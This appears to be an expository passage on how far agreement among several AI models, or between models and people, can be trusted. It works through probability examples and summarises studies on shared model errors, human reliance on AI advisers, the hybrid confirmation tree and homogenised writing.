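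Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, which suggests that the benefit comes from differences between the models and not just from more time to think. But the jar and conference results compare each group with the average of its members, so they don't show that discussion beats the best single model. Some of the paper's statistical tests also compare thousands of random samples drawn from the same data, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The comparisons of each group with its own opening answers are better evidence, and they show a smaller but consistent improvement.

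### Which tasks suit a panel?

Averaging the answers of several models is a sensible default for estimates and forecasts, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It won't correct a bias that all the models share.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, a user who has tested several models on similar questions and found one clearly better should usually rely on that one, since weaker models may outvote it when it is right. A user without such evidence will probably do better with a small panel than with a model picked at random. In Kohli's tests, five models provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did.

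Voting between programs modestly improves reliability, and it works better when different models write the programs. Testing the programs on inputs with known correct outputs can expose a fault that they all share, as long as someone thinks to include an input that triggers it.

In hiring, and probably in lending or admissions, using different models has a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. If one employer's model underrates an applicant, applying to another employer helps only if that employer's model doesn't make the same mistake.

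Panels are least useful when all the models have learned the same misconception, such as a false medical claim that many websites repeat. Adding more models is unlikely to correct the error, and readers can't tell from the vote that the models share it.

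## What can a user conclude when several models agree or disagree?

Suppose a user asks three models whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and all three answer yes. From the matching answers alone, the user can't tell whether this is a question that every model gets wrong.

If each model is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and their errors are independent, then K models are all right with probability pᴷ and all wrong with probability qᴷ. On a yes-or-no question they agree in both cases, so the probability that a unanimous answer is right is

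pᴷ / (pᴷ + qᴷ) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᴷ)

If three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%. Their unanimous answers are therefore right about 98% of the time.

That figure drops to about 86% if half of each model's errors fall on questions where all three fail, as in the earlier example. The three are then all right on 63% of questions and all wrong on 10%, so they agree on 73% of questions instead of 52%. Someone who chose between the two panels by how often their members agreed would choose this one, even though its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

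Unanimity is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because independent models that make mistakes will usually give different wrong answers. With four options, and wrong ones that are equally tempting, the 98% becomes 99.8%. But if nearly all the mistakes are the same wrong answer, the figure stays close to 98%, as with a yes-or-no question.

### What a divided vote is worth

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula that also covers split votes on yes-or-no questions. If the majority leads by d votes and errors are independent, it is right with probability

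1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵈ)

Each dissenting vote cancels one vote for the majority, so only the size of the lead matters. An 8–6 vote among models provides the same evidence as a 2–0 vote.

| Accuracy of each model | Lead of 1 (2–1 or 3–2) | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 (3–0 or 4–1) | Lead of 5 (5–0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 99.9% |
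| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When five models split 3–2 on a question, the majority answer is no more reliable than the answer of one model asked alone. By asking the other four, the user has learned only that models disagree on the question.

How to respond when models disagree depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If two of three models, each 80% accurate, call a combination of drugs safe and the third warns against it, the warning has a one-in-five chance of being right. That chance would hardly matter if the question were a film's release date, but it is a serious risk with medicines. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems that merge several answers into one keep such warnings visible.

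### Larger panels disagree more often

Adding independent models makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes the panel look more divided. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side, since a lone dissenter could be one adviser's slip. The probability of a visible split among four or more advisers is

1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will all be right on about 12% of questions, and will split 19–1 in favour of the right answer on another 27%. At least two will be wrong on the remaining 61%. The majority will still be right more than 99.999% of the time. Two of the twenty will be wrong on average, so a user who sees two dissenters has no reason to think that the panel has failed.

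When advisers are less accurate, a visible split can become more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. This first happens with six advisers at 60% accuracy, fourteen at 70% and thirty-two at 75%. At 80% accuracy or above, it never happens with a panel of any size.

The boundary is at 80% because, at that accuracy, near-unanimity and a wrong majority become rare at about the same rate as the panel grows. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq), where p is each adviser's accuracy and q is 1 − p. At 80% accuracy both factors are 0.8. At 70% they are 0.7 and 0.92, so near-unanimity becomes rare faster. At 90% they are 0.9 and 0.6, so wrong majorities become rare faster.

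The boundary matters little to a user in practice, because a split and a correct majority usually occur together. Fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy split visibly on 95% of questions, have a correct majority on 94%, and do both on 89%. Sasahara and colleagues propose the crossing points as panel sizes at which to test different ways of presenting answers, but they don't claim that people's behaviour changes there.

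### Too little disagreement

Independent advisers of known accuracy should disagree by a predictable amount, so a panel that disagrees less may be sharing errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a dissent deficit. Measuring it requires many questions and an estimate of each model's accuracy, so a company that runs a panel could do it, but someone with a single question can't.

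The researchers simulated panels of fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy, using hidden scores like those in the earlier model of large panels.

| Correlation of hidden scores | Questions with a visible split | All fourteen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1 question in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 1 in 66 |

Easy questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose three models are each right on 99% of the easy half of an exam and 61% of the hard half, and their errors are otherwise independent. Their average accuracy is 80%, but all three agree on 63% of the questions, compared with 52% if every question were equally hard. Unequal accuracy among the models can also distort the comparison, in either direction. For example, a weak model that is often the only dissenter can keep the number of visible splits low. A shortage of splits is evidence of shared error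 only if it remains after sorting the questions by difficulty and allowing for each model's accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that its nine models were unanimous more than ten times as often as independent models with the same average accuracy would have been if all the sentence pairs were equally hard. Some of that difference must be due to easy pairs.

Frequent disagreement doesn't prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues describe four advisers who are all right on 50% of questions, split 2–2 on 40% and are all wrong on 10%. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.37. Yet they split 2–2 more often than independent advisers with the same accuracy would (40% compared with 26%).

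### When should unanimity lower confidence?

Sometimes an extra matching answer should make people less confident. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) work through the example of a police line-up in *Too good to be true*. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

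If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but thirteen raise it to only about 52%. In a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 5,000 times, because each misses him nearly half the time. In a biased one, all thirteen pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Biased line-ups are rare, but they account for nearly all the cases in which thirteen witnesses agree, and in them witnesses are as likely to pick an innocent suspect as a guilty one.

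Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, confidence should peak at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that a court must acquit a defendant if all its judges vote for death. The passage they quote from the Talmud gives a different reason, that the court should wait a day in case someone finds new points for the defence. On both explanations, unanimity is a warning that the court may have missed something.

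The shared-error example for language models works similarly. The table shows how often a unanimous answer is right when each model is 80% accurate.

| Number of models that all agree | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 46% |

Adding models to a panel makes it more likely that at least one will make an error of its own, but it doesn't remove the questions on which all of them fail. A dissenting vote is then reassuring, because it rules out a shared failure. With three models, a 2–1 majority is right 89% of the time, slightly more often than a unanimous panel.

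That result depends on the example's assumption that shared failures affect every model. In real panels, shared failures are less uniform. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right on only about 63% of pairs, so unanimity was still evidence that an answer was correct.

The line-up result also depends on honest witnesses rarely being unanimous. Twenty good models will nearly always agree that Paris is the capital of France, so their unanimity there is not suspicious. It is more suspicious on a question where good models should disagree, such as the correct reading of an ambiguous contract.

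### What agreement and disagreement justify

If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The user can conclude this without knowing how accurate the models are or how their errors correlate, so disagreement is a good reason to check a source other than the models. If the user has no time to do so, the majority's answer is the best guess, provided the models are about equally good and usually right on that kind of question.

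When several models agree, their answer is unlikely to be one model's slip, such as an arithmetic error or a misread date. Matching answers to a long calculation are therefore reassuring, but agreement is less reassuring on a subject with a popular myth, because all the models may have learned it.

The user's wording can also lead models to agree. Someone who asks three models why a medicine is dangerous may get three lists of dangers, just as the models in the Swedish study wrote in favour of whatever the request assumed. When a question has no right answer, such as whether a tax is fair, agreement shows only that the models lean the same way.

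### How people respond to a panel of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site make predictions with one, three or five AI advisers. Each person did one of three tasks, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, they made a prediction, read the advice and then made a final prediction.

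The advisers were decision trees, which are simple prediction programs, not different language models. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and GPT-4o wrote short explanations of their predictions. Participants were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

People with three advisers did better than people with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy was 73.7% compared with 70.6% on income, and median accuracy was 68% compared with 64% on dating. Someone who copied a single adviser would have scored 70%. There was no reliable difference on reoffending, and people with five advisers did not reliably beat people with one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that panels have an optimal size, but each group had only about 30 people, too few to establish that three advisers are better than five.

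The pattern of votes made more difference. When the majority of five advisers disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched to the majority's answer this often:

| Task | All five agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

After a 4–1 vote, people's final predictions were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. After a 3–2 vote, accuracy did not reliably improve on any task, and people's confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from conflicting opinions.

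People may also have had little to gain from following a 3–2 majority. If errors were independent and each adviser were 70% accurate, a 3–2 majority that disagreed with a 64% accurate person would be right only 57% of the time, compared with 88% for a 4–1 majority. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 2–1 vote should be as informative as a 3–2 vote, and people with three advisers did improve after 2–1 votes. Perhaps five advisers split 3–2 mainly on the hardest cases.

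Participants whose first answer was right usually abandoned it when all three advisers were wrong. On the income task, they kept the right answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. The corresponding figures were 42% and 75% for the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% for the dating task.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe this partly as pressure to conform, and some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But people should be more willing to switch when all the advisers agree, because unanimous advice is usually better, and the participants could not have known when it was wrong. Average ratings of pressure were also low, at 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no reliable effect on accuracy or on how much people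 relied on them.

### Do people notice that sources depend on one another?

To discount agreement properly, people have to notice that the sources might share a mistake. If three friends say that a restaurant has closed, but all of them read it in the same post, they provide only one report. Economists call the failure to allow for this overlap "correlation neglect". They have tested for it by giving one group independent pieces of information and another group equivalent information in pieces that overlap in a known way, and paying people for accurate estimates. The groups should reach the same estimates, but when the overlap is complicated enough, many people fail to identify it or think it through. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent information changes their estimates considerably.

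People who neglect correlation can also trust a group of sources too little. In another set of experiments, people gave strongly correlated signals too much weight and weakly correlated ones too little. Users might similarly rely too much on a panel of near-identical models and too little on a varied one.

A harder test is whether people can recognize evidence that is too good to be true. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020), in *Too Good to be True*, a plan they registered before collecting data, describe an experiment in which people guess whether a hidden urn is red or blue. Each urn holds three balls of its own colour and two of the other. Participants see three draws, with each ball going back before the next. But if the urn is red, there is a 50% chance that all three signals will be blue regardless of what is in it. (For some participants the colours are reversed.)

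| Blue signals out of three | Probability that the urn is blue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 29% |

Three blue signals are evidence for red, even though two are good evidence for blue. A red urn produces three blue signals 53% of the time, mostly because of the misleading rule, while a blue urn does so 22% of the time. Someone who ignored the rule would guess blue after three blue signals, and that guess would be wrong 71% of the time.

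*Too Good to Be True* (Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that people performed poorly overall, and that groups of three did little better or worse than individuals. It summarizes the finding as people often treating correlated signals as independent. The participants had read instructions and answered control questions first, so they presumably knew the rule. Someone who consults three chatbots has a harder problem, because nobody has told them how often the models fail together.

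## Which ways of using models keep human judgments independent?

Warnings did not stop opinionated assistants from shifting their users' views, and people often fail to discount sources that overlap. Another approach is to have people decide before they see a model's answer. The answer then can't influence that decision, although the person and the model may still make the same mistake for other reasons.

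### Advice and separate answers

AI usually acts as an adviser:

1. The model gives its answer.
2. A person sees it, sometimes after forming a first opinion.
3. The person makes the decision.

The hybrid confirmation tree keeps the two judgments apart:

1. A person and a model each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the model's answer, decides.

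Suppose that on yes-or-no questions each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| First person and model | How often | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 56% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 9.8% |
| Only the model right | 24% | 16.8% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 82.6% |

The second person decides 38% of the questions, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 human judgments per question. A majority vote of three people would be right 78.4% of the time and would need an average of 2.42 judgments per question, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed.

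### Ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, taken from ten existing datasets. People had diagnosed skin cancer and bowel lesions, sorted beer and book reviews into positive and negative, looked for fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Only the headline experiment used a chatbot, an early version of ChatGPT.

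The researchers tested the tree on answers that people had given without AI, so nobody followed it when making a decision. They paired each person with every other person who had judged the same case, worked out the decision the tree would have produced, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the intervals for four individual datasets included zero.

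The difference arose when the person and the AI disagreed:

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Right after seeing advice | 34% | 80% |
| Right after a second person decides | 71% | 47% |

People with an adviser mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person in the tree sided with the AI more often than they did, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. At these rates, the tree does better than an adviser if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

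Doctors also seem to underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses after AI assistance, but sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

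In the ten datasets, the tree used a second person's judgment in 20–49% of cases, while each advised person worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may come from that extra judgment. A real second person would also know that the case was disputed, which might change how they decide.

### When advice does better

The tree depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In the hotel-review dataset, people without help were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Copying the AI would have been far more accurate than using a tree that left disputes to a near-random guess.

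Showing people advice can also be more accurate than the tree if they are good at telling when the advice is right. In the worked example, people would be right about 75% of the time if they responded to disagreement as people did in the ten datasets. To match the tree, they would have to accept about 64% of the correct advice they disagreed with, instead of 34%, while still rejecting 80% of the bad advice.

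Explanations are supposed to help with this. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw some explanation of the AI's judgment. They judged the tree better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three, all of which used the hotel reviews. The count of 11 overstates the evidence against explained advice, because three of those 11 conditions showed people highlighted words or examples without the AI's verdict. Among the other eight, only the advantage for skin cancer had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

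The tree's benefit also depends on who the second person is. Its advantage over advice was 8 points among people with the lowest unaided accuracy and 1.9 points among the most accurate. Every group did slightly worse with the tree than with advice when the second person was a low performer. An expensive expert is therefore most useful for settling disputes, which are a minority of cases.

### Results and costs of the tree

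*The hybrid confirmation tree*, by much of the same team, compares the method with a majority of three people. In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people. These results, too, come from recombining existing answers.

However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. According to the mathematics in the same paper, the tree can beat both the AI and a human majority if the AI is slightly more accurate than people and their errors don't overlap too much. But real errors do overlap, and if the second person in the worked example sided with the AI as often as in the ten datasets, the tree's accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 79.6%, just below the AI's 80%.

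An organization might still prefer the tree when the law or public trust requires a human decision, because at least one person endorses every result. It can also adjust the AI to avoid the more harmful kind of mistake. In cancer screening, for example, the AI could flag a scan even when the probability of cancer is low, so two people would have to call the scan clear to overrule it.

### Independent judgments can produce dependent decisions

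Keeping people's answers separate doesn't make the final decisions independent if every organization uses the same model. Suppose many hospitals use the tree from the worked example, each with its own staff. Each hospital's decision is right 91% of the time when the model is right, but only 49% of the time when the model is wrong, because a correct decision then requires two people in a row to be right.

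The errors of any two hospitals would correlate at about 0.20. If the hospitals instead showed their staff the model's answer, and the staff responded as in the ten datasets, the correlation would be about 0.05. The tree would still be more accurate at each hospital, but with it, the majority vote of many hospitals would be wrong whenever the model was. If staff saw the model's answer as advice, each hospital would be right 56% of the time when the model was wrong, so the majority vote could overrule the model.

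The ten datasets show the same weakness. When the AI was wrong, the tree's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than that of people working without AI and 12 points lower than that of people advised by AI.

The tree does preserve the first people's unaided answers, though. A health service could pool them across hospitals and compare the result with the model's answer. That comparison would be much less informative if staff saw the model's answer before recording their own.

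### An experiment in which advice reduced shared errors

Seeing an AI's answer doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees in China classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Some received AI help while learning, some while diagnosing, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI, an image classifier, was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

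The trainees worked individually. The researchers then calculated how accurate a majority vote of three trainees would have been, and how accurate it would have been if the three trainees' errors were independent.

| AI help | One trainee right | Majority of three right | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
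| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during diagnosis cut the loss due to shared errors from 5.1 to 2.3 points. The trainees were probably making the same mistakes on the same misleading scans, and the AI corrected many of those mistakes. Trainees who had help only during diagnosis also rejected 67% of the AI's wrong answers, which in the shared-adviser model is enough for a large majority to overrule it. But the AI was wrong on only five scans, too few to show that trainees would usually catch its mistakes.

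The group that had AI help only during training lost the most to shared errors (6.4 points), even though its members diagnosed the scans without AI. People who learn from the same AI may therefore share errors even when they work alone. But in a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, some had AI help with the first 15 scans and none with the rest. On the later scans, they were more accurate and shared fewer errors than trainees who had never had help.

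### Do people and models make different mistakes?

Combining separate answers from people and models is worthwhile only if they fail on some different cases. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written medical cases. Each physician and model could list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

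The researchers combined the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. They weighted these points by how accurate the physicians or the particular model had been on a separate set of cases. Mixed groups did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding one physician improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

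A physician can correct some diagnostic errors that a second model would repeat. Models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55–65%. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than two models that were both wrong.

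But the errors of physicians and models were correlated, presumably because some cases were hard for both. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and in 62–70% of the cases that a model missed.

The physicians and models never worked together, so the study shows what a rule could achieve by combining their answers, not how a hospital team would perform. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues say the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. The models are now old, and newer ones may leave fewer errors for physicians to correct.

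### When people consult the model first

All these methods assume that people give their "independent" answers without consulting a model. Outside a supervised setting, they can easily ask a chatbot first.

Suppose both people in the worked example secretly copy the model on half of the questions. The table shows what happens to the tree.

| | Honest answers | Half copied |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that need a second person | 38% | 19% |
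| Final answer right | 83% | 81% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 90% | 84% |
| Final answer right when the model is wrong | 49% | 12% |

The procedure would have lost most of its ability to catch the model's mistakes, even though a manager would see fewer disputes, lower costs and almost no loss of accuracy. A falling rate of disagreement could be a sign of this, although it could also mean that the staff or the model had improved.

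Blocking access to chatbots until people have answered would help, but it gives up any time the chatbot might have saved them. The tree also needs a second qualified person, who may not be available in an emergency or a small clinic. Someone working alone can at least write down an answer before asking a model, and check another source if the model disagrees.

### Two assistants for one writer

Writing rarely has a single correct answer to vote on, so remedies for writing tasks aim to preserve variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested one such remedy. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with at least five minutes for each. They worked without AI, with one general assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), or with both models in different roles. For the argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments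 while the other commented on logic and evidence.

GPT-5.2, one of the two assistants, also graded the essays from 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini listed the main ideas in each essay, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar different people's ideas were.

| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality over no AI | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

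Both kinds of help improved quality, with no statistically reliable difference between them. Ideas were more alike with one assistant than with none (p = 0.033), while two assistants barely changed similarity. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was inconclusive (p = 0.065), and all the differences in similarity were small.

Some of the people with one assistant used Claude and others used ChatGPT, but their ideas still became more alike. Splitting users between two companies' models was therefore not enough to preserve variety. The benefit may have come from the specialized roles, but the experiment can't show this because it changed the roles and the number of models together. One model playing both roles might have worked equally well.

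People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. Only 247 of the 419 participants recruited produced two usable essays, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of those excluded were automated respondents. If so, similar experiments need to check that people wrote the answers.

### Would a personal assistant preserve variety?

An assistant that learns from each user's own writing might not pull everyone towards the same style. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out when this would happen in a mathematical model. They describe a person's style by how often features such as particular words or sentence structures appear. Over time, each writer settles on a mixture:

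writer's style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ is the weight that the writer gives to the assistant. If everyone has the same assistant and the same λ, the assistant's part is identical for everyone. The difference between two writers therefore shrinks to 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. Retraining the assistant on everyone's writing changes the common style but not this gap.

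Now suppose that each person's assistant learns a share ρ of its style from that person and the rest from the whole population. The population's part is the same for everyone, so two assistants differ by ρ times the difference between their users. Solving for the gap between the users gives

remaining difference = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

| Weight on the assistant (λ) | Shared assistant | Half learned from the user | Learned only from the user |
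|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 100% |

Partial personalization helps people who rely moderately on an assistant, but it does little for those who adopt most of its style. Commercial assistants are trained mainly on other people's text, so ρ is presumably well below 1 for most users.

Thejaswi and colleagues illustrated these results with simulated writers but did not test them on people. Their model also covers only style, not claims or reasoning. A personalized AI assistant could give a hundred people the same false claim, worded differently for each. Readers would then be more likely to mistake one error for a conclusion that a hundred people had reached independently, and counting shared phrases would not reveal the common source.
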